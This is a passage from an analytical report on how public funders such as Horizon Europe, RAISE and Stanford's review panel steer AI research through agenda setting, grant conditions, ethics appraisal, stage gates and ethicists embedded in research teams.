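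Earmarked funds can also be short-lived. In February 2026 the UK government announced a second round, and the UK AI Security Institute's website at one point gave summer 2026 as the expected date. By August, the institute considered a similar programme unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A doctoral student needs three or four years of funding, and a university will not create a permanent post on the basis of one round.

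### The EU's money for AI in science

The EU's current flagship, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), has a different purpose, which is to bring together computing power, data, researchers and funding. The Commission created it in October 2025, when it adopted a strategy for AI in science. The strategy assigned €58 million under RAISE's pilot phase for research networks and doctoral training, and €600 million from Horizon Europe for access to computing power. The Commission also planned to double Horizon Europe's annual spending on AI to more than €3 billion.

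The €58 million is nearly twice the first round of the Alignment Project, but its main purpose is to train and attract people who can advance AI or use it in other sciences. Safety researchers can benefit too, but they have to compete with everyone else. RAISE therefore steers research quite strongly towards more AI in European laboratories. A funder that wanted a fixed share for safety or evaluation would have to write it into the budget.

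In this agenda, responsibility mostly concerns how scientists use AI. In the June 2026 text for the next programme, the Council of the EU cites the strategy and calls for "responsible, ethical, and human-centric use" of AI. The Council also asks the Commission to monitor how AI affects research, including the quality of the proposals that applicants submit. This request is sensible because software can write a grant application in minutes, but it has little bearing on which AI systems the EU should pay researchers to develop.

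### Goals set with citizens

Each of Horizon Europe's five missions starts from a public goal and funds whatever research might help reach it. The missions cover cancer, adaptation to climate change, oceans and waters, soil health, and climate-neutral cities. The cities mission, for example, aims for 100 climate-neutral cities by 2030. None of the missions is about AI, but the same method could be applied to it. The goal might be that by 2035 every deaf patient in Europe will be able to follow a medical appointment in their own sign language. People with no technical knowledge could argue usefully about that goal, and engineers could compete to meet it in different ways.

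Citizens had a limited role in the existing missions. EU institutions chose the five areas, and boards of appointed experts then proposed goals within them after holding events with citizens. Citizens could therefore influence what the EU should do about cancer, but not whether cancer should be a mission. For agenda setting, the important choice is whether discussions with citizens begin before or after officials choose the problems.

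Missions suit problems with a clear end point. "Make AI safe" has none, because new systems bring new dangers, so a funder would have to break it into smaller goals that experts could check. A research funder running a mission also tends to favour research as the answer. Deaf patients, for example, might prefer more human interpreters, which a research programme cannot provide.

Support for the missions is now fading. The Council of the EU would fund their research only until 2030, arguing that after years of research it is time to use the best solutions. Meanwhile, the European Commission has suggested eleven "moonshots", large projects that combine research with industrial investment. One is to develop the world's next generation of AI "by, with, and for European scientists and industry". This wording leaves out the people the AI would be used on.

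The AI moonshot also raises the question of what public money adds. In the same proposal, the Commission promises not to duplicate or crowd out private finance, yet private companies already spend enormous sums on developing more capable AI. The best argument for funding it anyway is that most of those companies are not European, so their spending does not give Europe the expertise or independence it wants. But that argument is about who should own the technology, and it does not show that the research would go undone without public money.

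### Refusing to fund some research

A funder can also rule out certain research altogether, as Horizon 2020 did with human reproductive cloning. An AI funder might refuse to pay for software that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs. Such a rule would be easy to apply and would not depend on an evaluator noticing the problem. Funders cannot leave this job to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because it bans some uses of AI but exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

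Refusing to fund research is milder than banning it, because scientists can still seek money elsewhere. This answers part of the objection based on academic freedom, but it also means that a refusal may not reduce the total amount of risky research. Refusal will have the most effect where public grants are the main source of money and the least where companies are eager to pay.

Deciding what not to fund is also hard. Software that finds security flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who break in, so refusing to fund the whole technique would hurt defenders too. A refusal is easier to defend when it concerns a specific purpose that few people would want to support, but legislators can still reverse it. Horizon 2020 funded only civilian research and Horizon Europe began with the same rule, but EU governments now want to drop it.

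### The proposal for 2028 to 2034

In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for the next Horizon Europe, nearly twice the current programme's budget. It tied the programme closely to a new European Competitiveness Fund, which would combine 14 existing funding instruments. The Commission proposed €234.3 billion for the fund, and Parliament's industry and research committee wants €264.35 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026).

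The table shows how the Council of the EU's text provisionally divides the €175 billion and who would have the most say over the topics in each part.

| Part of the programme | Budget | Who would mainly choose the topics |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent science | €44.1 billion | Mostly researchers, through open competitions |
| Competitiveness | €68.3 billion | The Commission, in work programmes under the competitiveness fund |
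| Society | €7.6 billion | The Commission, in Horizon Europe's own work programmes |
| Innovation | €38.8 billion | Mostly applicants, with some calls on set challenges |
| European Research Area (infrastructure and weaker research systems) | €16.3 billion | The Commission, with governments guiding the choice of infrastructure |

The link to the fund affects the direction of research more than the total budget does. Competitiveness would receive 39% of the budget, nine times as much as society, and many AI projects would fit naturally under its €16.9 billion for digital research. Officials would choose the topics for those projects under a fund whose purpose is to strengthen European industry. Concern for growth did not exclude outsiders from food research in Horizon 2020, so it need not exclude them from AI research. But it would be harder to question whether an AI product was needed at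 all under the competitiveness heading than under the society heading.

#### Military uses

The Commission proposed that the programme "may support dual-use actions", meaning research with both civilian and military uses. Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme* reports that research ministers supported this in September 2025 on condition that there were limits. By June 2026 they had gone further. The Council of the EU text requires a "dual-use by design approach", with some calls exclusively for dual-use technologies, and also allows dual-use work in open calls. The European Innovation Council, the part of the programme that backs risky new companies, could fund start-ups' defence applications up to a cap that governments have not yet agreed. A separate programme under the competitiveness fund would pay for dedicated defence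 research.

As the EU extended its research and innovation funding to defence, it opened a €100 million call in June 2026 to help defence companies grow (EUbusiness, *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call*, 2026).

Supporters can reasonably say that the old separation between civilian and military research was partly artificial. An army can use a civilian project's published method for steering drones even if the grant agreement never mentioned defence, and European governments now have urgent reasons to want such technology. But the civilian rule gave reviewers a fairly simple test. Most general AI techniques have military uses, so without the rule reviewers have to decide which uses are acceptable, which is harder. Secrecy could also narrow the discussion, as it did in Horizon 2020's security projects.

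#### Ethics and citizens

The European Commission kept ethics and research integrity among the principles the programme should promote, along with scientific freedom, gender equality and open science. The Council's version of the passage refers to "all" the principles of European research policy and describes gender equality at length, but no longer names ethics. Elsewhere, the Council lists ethical violations as a risk to research security, alongside foreign interference and the leaking of critical technology. These changes put more weight on protecting European research from interference and leaks than on examining its purposes.

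Citizen involvement remains mainly in the definition of open science, which includes "involving citizens and end users in research and innovation". The programme would have to encourage open science, which is weaker than making it an award criterion. The social sciences would get stronger support, through dedicated calls and a general requirement to include them across the programme. An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), listed civic engagement and participatory research under the society heading. It linked participatory research to making research more relevant and acceptable to society, and also aimed to ease public acceptance of new technologies. Officials had much the same mix of motives after the dispute over GM food.

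#### Who would set the priorities

Governments and Parliament disagree about who should advise the Commission. Science|Business lists the question among four politically sensitive issues that governments had to resolve before agreeing on a position. Under the process they chose, a committee of national research officials would advise first, and the Commission would then write a strategic document covering several years. National representatives on the programme committee would make recommendations on the overall direction. They would also gain more control over the work programmes, because the Council of the EU text would stop the Commission from adopting one if the committee gave no opinion on it. The European Research Council's work programme would be exempt from this stricter voting procedure.

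Parliament's committee prefers a council of at least 30 independent experts from science, industry and civil society. They would advise on priorities and on how to divide the money, and help draft calls for proposals. This comes closer than anything in the governments' text to giving outsiders a role while the topics are still open. How much it would achieve depends on who appoints the experts and how many seats go to civil society, because a council made up almost entirely of scientists and executives might produce much the same topics as before. Its advice could also be ignored. An advantage of the governments' version is that ministers answer to voters, though few voters will hear what their representative said about a work programme.

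The committee also wants to raise the budget to €200 billion and protect the independence of the European Research Council and the European Innovation Council. University associations had campaigned for a similar sum and for keeping the programme separate from the competitiveness fund. One of them, CESAER (2026), which represents universities of science and technology, published its own legal amendments in March 2026 to supplement a joint set from December 2025.

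The Council reached its partial position on 26 June 2026, according to ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026). It left out the budget, which depends on a deal over all EU spending for the period. European affairs ministers were still due to debate that spending in October, according to the agenda in the Council of the EU's *General Affairs Council* (2026). Parliament's committee adopted its position on 10 November, about two months later than planned, by 67 votes to 1 with 18 abstentions. The Brussels Times reported the next day that the full Parliament still had to approve it, and that talks could start only once governments had agreed a complete mandate, including the budget. The programme is due to begin on 1 January 2028, and the Commission will need its first work programmes ready by about then.

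## Attaching conditions to AI research grants

A funder that leaves responsible conduct out of its topics can still attach conditions to its grants at five points. It can limit who may apply through eligibility rules, influence who wins through award criteria, and require an ethics appraisal after a proposal wins but before the grant agreement is signed. It can also write duties into the agreement, or withhold part of the money until the project passes a stage gate, a scheduled review that decides whether the project may continue.

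| Where the condition applies | Who decides | What the team can lose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The funder's staff | The chance to compete | Good teams drop out for lack of a document |
| Award criterion | Outside evaluators | Points, and perhaps the grant | Every applicant writes the text, including the losers |
| Ethics appraisal | Ethics experts and the funder | The grant | Expert time and a later start |
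| Contract term | The funder's project officers and auditors | Part of the grant | Somebody has to keep checking |
| Stage gate | A review panel | All the money still unpaid | Delay, with staff on the payroll while they wait |

### Eligibility rules and award criteria

A condition is strictest when it is an eligibility rule, and it takes the least work to administer if officials can check it without reading the science. The EU has recently used eligibility rules for security. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) bars organisations based in China from innovation actions, which are grants for testing products and bringing them to market. For some of these grants in AI and nine other critical technologies, the Commission also excludes Chinese-controlled companies based elsewhere.

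Responsible conduct is harder to turn into a yes-or-no question. A funder could require any institute that trains large models to have a written policy on who may copy the models, but an institute can write one quickly and then ignore it. Small institutes and newcomers are also the most likely to lack the right document, however careful they are.

Award criteria allow for finer judgements. Horizon Europe's outside evaluators score most proposals out of 5 for excellence, impact and implementation. A proposal that scores less than 3 on any of them, or less than 10 in total, fails, and the rest compete on their totals. But evaluators do not score the many aspects of each criterion separately. They consider the involvement of citizens and users only "where appropriate", as one part of the open science practices they assess when judging a proposal's method under excellence, so a team that ignores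 it can still score very well.

A condition may work better as a tie-break. When proposals have equal scores, the Commission first favours those covering parts of the topic that higher-ranked proposals missed. It then compares their scores for excellence and impact, and after that the gender balance among the leading researchers. A funder could add responsible practice to this list without letting it outweigh scientific merit, which would answer the most common objection from basic scientists.

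Evaluators have almost no opportunity to question a project's purpose. *Horizon Europe Proposal Evaluation* (2025), the European Commission's standard briefing for evaluators, does not require them to comment on ethics, and it requires them to judge each proposal against the official criteria and the topic "and nothing else". For example, an evaluator who thinks schools should not have software that reads children's emotions has no designated place to say so.

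Even aspects that do count can get only cursory attention from evaluators. LERU, an association of 24 research universities, analysed 129 evaluation reports on proposals from 2022 that had scored above the threshold. On average, evaluators wrote 64 words of praise about a proposal's method and 16 about its treatment of gender. Many of their comments on open science reused keywords from the criteria and could have applied to almost any good proposal. LERU also found that the award criteria mentioned engagement with citizens, while the evaluators' briefing covered it only with a general reference to open science practices "beyond mandatory". LERU's members apply for this money themselves, and their sample was not representative, but readers can check the difference in wording by comparing the two documents.

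### The rule on robust AI

When Horizon Europe began, the European Commission's *Evaluation form (HE FPA)* (2021) required evaluators to say whether a project would use or develop AI and, if so, to judge the system's technical robustness. Robustness meant resistance to attack, a fallback plan in case of failure, and accurate, reliable and reproducible results.

The requirement started badly. According to LERU, the spring 2022 proposal template did not mention robustness, so applicants were judged on something they had not been asked to write about. The Commission added robustness to the template in November 2022. Evaluators of digital and industrial projects commented on it in detail, while those of culture and society projects rarely mentioned AI.

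By 2025 the Commission had removed the robustness section from its proposal templates and evaluation forms, according to FFG's *Horizon Europe Calls 2025 Important Changes in Proposal Templates and Evaluation Process* (2025), a fact sheet from Austria's research funding agency. The Commission's briefing for evaluators confirms the change and presents it as a simplification of the proposal template. Since the 2025 work programme, applicants have had to demonstrate robustness only if the topic requires it, and evaluators assess it only then. The Commission also removed a principle on avoiding significant environmental harm from the templates in the same round.

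Simplification is a reasonable ground for dropping the requirement that applicants address the robustness of their AI. An ecologist who uses standard software to count birds in photographs has little to say about its resistance to attack, and a compulsory paragraph on the subject leaves less space for the ecology. Evaluators can still mark down a poor AI method. According to *Should applicants address the ethics section* (Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions blog, 2025), applicants for postdoctoral fellowships no longer have to address the robustness of their AI, but they should describe it as they would any other key method.

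But the Commission also dropped the robustness requirement for systems that advise doctors. It now applies only if the officials who write a topic include it, and they have less space than before. According to the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Introduction* (2025), the new work programme is 33% shorter than the one for 2023 and 2024 and has 35% fewer topics. Even general requirements in Horizon 2020 were often lost by accident between the work programme and the individual call. It is hard to say how much this matters, because the Commission's interim evaluation of Horizon Europe does not examine whether the paragraphs on robustness ever made an AI system more robust.

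### An AI project's route through ethics appraisal

AI has also been a listed issue in the EU's ethics appraisal since 2021. Suppose a university and a robotics company propose a robot that helps care-home staff lift residents and monitors the residents' faces for signs of pain. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) sets out the steps the team would have to take.

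The team must first complete a self-assessment in the application form. It answers yes-or-no questions in a table of ten categories and lists the pages of the proposal that deal with them. For the robot, it would have to answer yes on human participants, personal data and AI, and perhaps on misuse of results. It then has up to 5,000 characters to discuss the ethics of its objectives, methods and likely impact, and up to another 5,000 to explain how it will comply with the law and ethical principles. The team could use this space to ask whether residents would end up seeing fewer people, but if it is in a hurry it could write only about consent forms and data storage.

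Around the time of the scientific evaluation, the Commission screens the proposal with help from independent ethics experts. They can clear it, clear it with conditions, or send it for a full assessment. One possible condition is that the team appoints an independent ethics adviser. The robot proposal would probably go to full assessment, because the guide's examples of serious or complex issues include sensitive personal data and AI that works with people.

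For the assessment, the team supplies more information, and the experts give their opinion before anyone signs the grant agreement. They can clear the project, attach requirements to it, or ask for further information and a second assessment. If they don't clear the project after the second assessment, the Commission cannot fund it. Any requirements go into the grant agreement as deliverables, items the team must hand over, such as an approval from a local ethics committee. The Commission can carry out checks and audits later, and the team should report any substantial new issue.

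Experts with no stake in the science have the formal power to stop a project that has already been selected for funding, but most projects now pass without conditions. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) covers 14,969 funded projects that had gone through the appraisal by January 2025. Reviewers cleared 90.6% of them without conditions and attached conditions to 9.4%, compared with 44% and 55% under Horizon 2020. The Commission thinks the likely cause is a reform that concentrates the effort on serious or complex cases.

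The figures cover all fields and don't count AI separately. They also don't show how often the experts refused clearance, because the refused proposals never became funded projects.

The drop in conditions could mean that reviewers have stopped demanding pointless paperwork, or that they now miss real problems. The Commission cannot tell which, because nobody monitors the quality of the appraisals. It knows of no increase in incidents, but that is only mildly reassuring if nobody is looking for them. In estimating how much work the reform saved, it also assumes that projects were no more ethically complex than before, which is doubtful because AI spread through most of the sciences in those years.

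### Duties in the grant agreement

A grant agreement can make promises in a proposal binding. Horizon Europe partly funds Eurostars, a scheme for small innovative companies that requires this of the ethics self-assessment. According to Eureka's *How to perform your Ethics Self-Assessment* (2026), a successful applicant's self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement and may create obligations that the funder can later check or audit.

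The effect of a grant condition depends on its wording. An agreement funding a protein-design model could forbid the team to publish until two outside laboratories have tested whether the model helps to design toxins. A project officer with no training in biology could check that the laboratories' reports exist and predate publication. If the team has only promised to "consider the social implications" of its work, it can hardly break that promise, and an auditor will have nothing to check.

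Contract terms therefore suit known dangers with known precautions. They are less useful for dangers that appear later. AI research changes quickly, so by the second year of a grant, a team may be building on a model that did not exist when it signed. The funder can require the team to report such changes, but then relies on the team to notice them and to volunteer information that could delay its own work.

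### Stanford's review before the money arrives

Stanford University goes further and withholds the whole grant until a review of the project's effects on society is complete. It set up this Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill a gap left by ordinary ethics boards at American universities, which protect people who take part in experiments. Under federal rules, those boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from research, and most AI research is outside their authority.

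*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the review works. Applicants to the university's main AI grant programme submit a short statement with their proposal, naming the most serious risks to society and explaining what they will do about them. The programme first chooses proposals on merit. A panel of academics from fields including computer science, medicine and anthropology then reads the statements for those proposals. The panel can approve a project, return it with comments, ask to talk to the researchers or, on rare occasions, reject it. When the review is complete, the panel makes its recommendation and the programme releases the money.

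In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It returned comments at least once on all the large proposals and on 29% of those for smaller seed grants. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, research plans that left out affected people, dual use and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again.

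These percentages come from a small sample. The journal version, *Ethics and society review*, has 95% confidence intervals of 37% to 77% for the influence on design and 87% to 100% for the willingness to return. Intervals that wide correspond to about 26 respondents, so the 58% represents roughly 15 researchers.

The review has since grown. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported to the US National Science Foundation that the panel had considered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Bias came up as a risk in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and loss of privacy in 45%.

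One case concerned an algorithm for predicting whether new chemicals would be toxic. The examples in the form helped the researchers realise that someone could use the algorithm to find poisons. They offered to publicise its intended uses and to monitor how people used it. The panel asked for stronger measures, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the panel voluntarily, and the panel began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

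The toxicity case is encouraging, but the people who run the review chose it. Their percentages show how often risks came up, and a risk that comes up in four projects out of five may be a general feature of AI that the panel would mention anyway. Neither account follows projects to completion, so neither shows whether the researchers kept their promises or whether the resulting systems did less harm. Stanford HAI suggests that the review may have a lasting effect on how researchers work, but offers no measurements of their later research. The survey had no comparison group and relied on the reports of researchers who might need to pass the review again.

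The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that a university can require every applicant to an AI programme to discuss harm to society, and withhold the money until they do, without driving researchers away. Critics of the EU's policy often doubted this. But Stanford gives up most of its leverage when it pays out the grant. After that, the panel looks at the project once a year as part of the researcher's annual report.

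### A gate before an experiment, and a statement after it

A gate in the middle of a project lets funders take account of what the team has learned since the start, when it knew least about what it would find. The best-known example comes from geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. In 2010 Britain's research councils funded Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), a project that studied whether reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet. The team also planned to test a delivery system by pumping water up a hose to a balloon about a kilometre above the ground.

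Although the water would have harmed nobody, the test was a step towards a technology that could affect everyone, so the funder made it conditional on a stage gate. In June 2011 an independent panel examined whether the test was safe and legal, and whether the team had explained its purpose clearly, considered how others might use the technology, and found ways to learn what the public thought. The panel was satisfied about safety and legality but wanted more work on the rest. The funder postponed the test, and campaign groups called for its cancellation. In 2012 the team abandoned it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that created a possible conflict of interest. The laboratory and computer studies went ahead.

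Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten used SPICE as the case study in their 2013 paper on the process dimensions. They had helped govern the project, so they were not neutral observers. No one can say how much the gate achieved by itself, because the patent or the campaign might have stopped the test anyway. But the panel could ask what the technology was for while the answer could still delay the experiment, and that hardly ever happened in Horizon 2020. It also helped that the balloon test was separate from the rest of the project, so the funder could delay the test without putting the other researchers out of work.

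AI projects seldom have a step as visible as launching a balloon. A team could take the equivalent step, such as training a model on data about dangerous viruses, over a weekend on rented computers. A funder would therefore have to define in advance what brings a project to the gate, such as a certain amount of computing power, a type of data, the first trial on patients or the public release of a model.

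Conditions can also apply at the end of a project, when researchers publish. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Authors who thought this did not apply to their paper could say so. The next year the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Bernstein and colleagues consider such requirements worthwhile, but point out that conferences enforce them only when the research is over. By then the team has already chosen its data, its model and the people it will consult. One advantage of impact statements over grant conditions is that they also reach company researchers who have no grant but want to publish at the conference.

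### What a promise is worth

It matters whether a funder rewards the promise of responsible work or the work itself. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a team applies for €2 million to build an AI system that reads medical scans. Doing the responsible work properly would cost €60,000, which would pay for tests on patient groups that are rare in the data and for patients' time discussing the design.

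If promising this work raises the team's chance of winning by one percentage point, the promise is worth 1% of €2 million, or €20,000, in return for a few hours of writing. Doing the work after winning would cost €60,000 and bring in nothing more, so a team that thinks only about money writes the promise and skips the work. Giving responsibility more weight in the scoring does not change this. If the promise raised the chance of winning by ten percentage points, it would be worth €200,000, but skipping the work would still save €60,000.

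Now suppose the funder holds back €800,000 until reviewers have checked the work. Skipping the work still saves the team €60,000 but puts €800,000 at risk. The team is therefore better off doing the work if the chance that reviewers would catch it is above 7.5% (€60,000 divided by €800,000).

The amount a funder can withhold has to be much larger than the cost of the responsible innovation work. This matters for the EU because half of Horizon Europe's call budget for 2026 and 2027 will go out as lump sums, under which the Commission pays for completed packages of work without checking receipts. If a funder made the responsible innovation work a separate package worth €60,000 and withheld only that amount, a team that skipped the work would break even at worst. The funder therefore has to make some of the money for the technical work depend on it too.

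Teams must also believe that the funder will withhold money. If it forgives half of the teams that reviewers catch, the break-even point doubles to 15%. According to the Commission's interim evaluation, the rate of reductions in completed lump-sum grants has stayed below 1%. Perhaps almost everyone did the work, but applicants could also conclude that the Commission seldom withholds money.

Reviewers will sometimes fail a team that did everything it promised. If they fail 3% of honest teams, they must catch more than 10.5% of dishonest ones before teams gain more by being honest, because the gap between the two rates must still exceed 7.5 percentage points. A wrongly failed team might have to dismiss staff within weeks, so a gate needs a quick appeal process.

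Many researchers would do the work anyway, because they care about the patients or their own reputation. The calculation applies to the others, and to conscientious researchers who have to justify spending €60,000 on it when the project is running late.

### Box-ticking, paperwork and AI-written applications

Researchers who have filled in many ethics tables will suspect that a stage gate would only add more paperwork. Their concern is reasonable, because the calculation assumes that reviewers can tell real work from an imitation. If a convincing imitation costs €10,000 and always passes, withholding more money won't give researchers a financial reason to do the real work. Reviewers also take short cuts. The evaluation form required evaluators to explain a "no" or "partially" on its question about environmental harm, and LERU suspected that this tempted them to choose "yes" or "not applicable".

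Funders can best protect themselves against empty promises by asking for claims specific enough to be proved wrong. Stanford HAI gives the example of a team that plans a decision tool for doctors and promises that it will augment their judgement, not replace it. The panel might ask how the design would achieve that. A funder with a stage gate could also ask for a result, such as how often doctors in a trial accepted the tool's advice when it was wrong. A dishonest team could still invent the figure, but that would be research fraud, which carries much heavier penalties than writing a vague paragraph.

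Paperwork is a more serious objection, because most of it falls on applicants who don't win a grant. The Commission's interim evaluation estimates that preparing a Horizon Europe proposal costs €21,000 to €32,000 on average, and that all proposals so far have cost €1.9 billion to €2.8 billion. Suppose a new section on responsibility takes each applicant two days to write and one applicant in six wins. Applicants would then spend twelve days writing for every project funded, and ten of those days would be spent by teams that lose.

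A funder can avoid most of this waste by asking only funded projects. The Commission did so for research data in 2025. According to FFG, applicants no longer have to describe their data management at length, and funded projects must deliver a detailed plan by their sixth month. The Commission could have treated AI robustness the same way instead of removing it from the general template.

Ethics appraisal is also unlikely to be the main cause of delays in EU grants. The average time from the application deadline to a signed agreement rose from 187 days under Horizon 2020 to 240 under Horizon Europe, even though the share of projects with ethics conditions fell steeply. A stage gate would still need reviewers who understand both the technology and the people it affects, and such reviewers are scarce. Stanford HAI suggests adding one or two of them to existing review panels, which may take less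 time than setting up a separate process. Reserving gates for projects that could do serious harm would still be sensible.

The newest objection is that AI lets applicants make promises with almost no effort. Science|Business reports that success rates in some Horizon Europe calls have fallen as low as 2%. Denmark's science minister, Christina Egelund, blames AI-generated applications for similar pressure on funders in her country, although other factors have contributed. The Commission is also concerned and has discussed the problem with national audiences. Two of the three topics in *Evaluation Processes*, a Commission presentation in Lisbon (Vergara, 2026), were the use of AI in proposals and evaluation, and the growing number of applicants for each grant.

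Under the Commission's current rules, applicants may use AI to write a proposal if they disclose which tools they used and how. Evaluators may not penalise applicants for using AI, and may not use AI to do the assessment. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* that AI-written proposals give funders less information about whether the applicants can do the research. They also doubt that people will disclose their use of AI voluntarily. They cite research in which only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclosed any AI help, and readers thought less of a manuscript once they knew about the AI help.

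If a chatbot can write a flawless statement on responsibility in seconds, evaluators learn very little from reading one. This is a good reason not to award points for such statements. It also weakens Stanford's method, which starts from a written statement, though the panel can still question the researchers in person. It is a much weaker argument against a gate that depends on work the team has done. AI can write the report for a gate too, so reviewers would have to check more than the report. They could run the system on cases the team has not seen, or phone some of the patients the team says it consulted.

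AI may also make it cheaper to do the work honestly. If AI agents did most of the testing in the medical example and cut its cost from €60,000 to €20,000, doing the work would be cheaper on average than not doing it once the chance of detection passed 2.5%. The patients' time would still cost the same.

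## Placing ethicists inside AI research teams

A stage gate works only for decisions that a funder can foresee. Most choices in an AI project come up between reviews and look purely technical at the time, such as whether to drop incomplete patient records from a dataset. Embedded ethics puts an ethicist or social scientist inside the team while it makes those choices. This person goes to the meetings, learns enough of the technical work to follow it, and asks about decisions before the team makes them.

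### What the embedded person does each week

The best-documented method is socio-technical integration research (STIR). Erik Fisher developed it during a 33-month study of a laboratory, then led a project at Arizona State University to test whether a shorter version would work elsewhere. A social scientist joined each laboratory, ideally for 12 weeks, and regularly asked researchers a set of questions about their current work.

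The questions follow the parts of a decision. They cover what the researcher is trying to do and what problem has come up, which goals, costs and values are relevant, what else the researcher could do, and whom each option might affect.

Suppose a doctoral student is training software to transcribe emergency calls, and this week she is deleting recordings that are too unclear to use. At first she says there is nothing to decide, because everyone cleans their data. When the embedded ethicist asks who is on those recordings, she plays a few and hears children and people with strong accents. When he asks what else she could do, she thinks of paying someone to transcribe 200 of them by hand. The next week he asks what happened to the idea. She can drop it, because the method leaves every decision to the researchers.

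Fisher calls this "midstream modulation" because it happens after someone has chosen the topic and before there is a product. Sociotechnical integration research (STIR) divides it into three stages. In the first, social and ethical matters influence the work without anyone noticing. In the second, the researchers begin to notice them, and in the third, they deliberately take them into account.

Getting to the second stage can take weeks. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) reports that researchers typically began by denying that they made decisions. One laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a doctoral student in political science, "We don't really make decisions around here." A participant in the same study later ended a session by saying, "I guess this really is a decision!" Conley had earned some standing by then because she had learned to do the laboratory's DNA-copying experiments well.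 Another embedded student took a graduate physics course so that she could follow her hosts' work.

### What changed in the laboratories

Fisher's final project report, in the grants database Grantome, covers 30 studies in 13 countries, in fields such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience. Researchers came to see their work differently in 93% of the studies and deliberated more about values in 83%. In 66%, they changed their procedures or the direction of their research.

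The results depended heavily on whether the embedded person used the questions. All 11 studies that used them frequently recorded a practical change, as did about 9 of the 11 that used them infrequently, judging from Fisher's percentages. None of the 8 studies that did not use them recorded any.

This was not an experiment, because the embedded students chose whether to use the questions. A friendly laboratory probably makes both regular sessions and changes more likely. The students also recorded the results, under the guidance of the man who had devised the method. Someone who asks about decisions every week will notice more changes, including some that would have happened anyway. Even so, 20 out of 22 against none out of 8 is a large gap. A funder that wants to try embedded ethics should pay for regular, structured sessions, not just for someone to be present in the laboratory.

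Most of the changes that Fisher and Guston describe were small. Several people in one laboratory went back to wearing lab coats, and a genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients. A researcher testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates had found nothing in the wet part of the cycle. After the dry part came up in a session, he switched to testing that and found much more. According to Fisher's final report, one laboratory also shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours. That saving has little to do with ethics, but it helps explain why the hosts often liked having these visitors.

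A researcher in environmental engineering said that discussing how he disposed of nanomaterials was "a waste of time". Soon afterwards, he stopped putting them in the municipal waste and called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous. The group could not determine this, and he concluded that such discussions can reveal policy gaps that only people working in the lab would notice.

These changes reduced some research risks, but there is much less evidence that embedding ethicists affects the direction of research. The nearest example is a laboratory in the United States where an embedded philosopher noticed that the group was justifying its work with two contradictory visions. The director thanked her and suggested that it might soon be time to reconsider the agenda, which falls short of changing it. A year and a half after another study, the director of the laboratory involved said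 that only some of the practical changes had lasted. He thought these were the ones connected with the student's own reasons for doing the research.

### Isolated work packages and sister projects

EU projects rarely worked like this. They divide their work into packages, each with its own tasks and staff, and a project could give RRI its own package. Tabarés and colleagues found that in security research these packages seemed isolated. One interviewee wondered whether the people in them dealt much with the rest of the project or were "just doing their own thing", and thought that training and monitoring throughout the project would work better.

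The separation went further in the "sister projects" in information technology, which had their own grants. A separate grant protects the ethicists' independence, but it also means a sister project can meet all its own deadlines and reporting requirements without any engineer changing anything. The Commission had some warning of this. According to Owen and colleagues, officials working on information technology were already concluding before Horizon 2020 that the usual research on ethical and social implications was inadequate for AI, robotics and brain simulation.

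The Human Brain Project, the largest case, had its ethics staff inside the project. It combined neuroscience with computing and ran from 2013 to 2023, with more than 100 partner organisations and a core budget of over €400 million, according to *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy*. According to *Beyond Research Ethics*, one of its 12 subprojects covered ethics and society, and that subproject's staff worked on foresight, philosophical questions and public engagement, and helped colleagues with ethical problems. EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that grew out of the project, says 3% to 5% of the budget went to ethical and social work, which would be at least €12 million. Part of that money funded a Foresight Lab in London, whose purpose was to anticipate the implications of the project's science, according to *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight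 Lab 2013-2020* (Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues, 2023).

According to CORDIS, the ethics staff could develop standard procedures for the project and raise concerns through several channels, including an independent advisory board. But *Putting embedded ethics and social science into practice* (Breuer, Witz and colleagues, 2024) cites members of the ethics programme who struggled to win the technical researchers' trust and to find any mechanism for influencing the project's direction.

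The project moved from its early emphasis on simulating the brain to building computing infrastructure for neuroscientists, and it reformed its leadership. But these changes came after high-profile criticism and a long public debate, which suggests that outside pressure achieved something the ethics staff could not.

### Medical AI and a robot for older people

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a proposal for embedded ethics in medical AI. In the most thorough version, one or more ethicists would belong to the project team from the first meeting until hospitals use the product. Organisations with less money could choose simpler versions.

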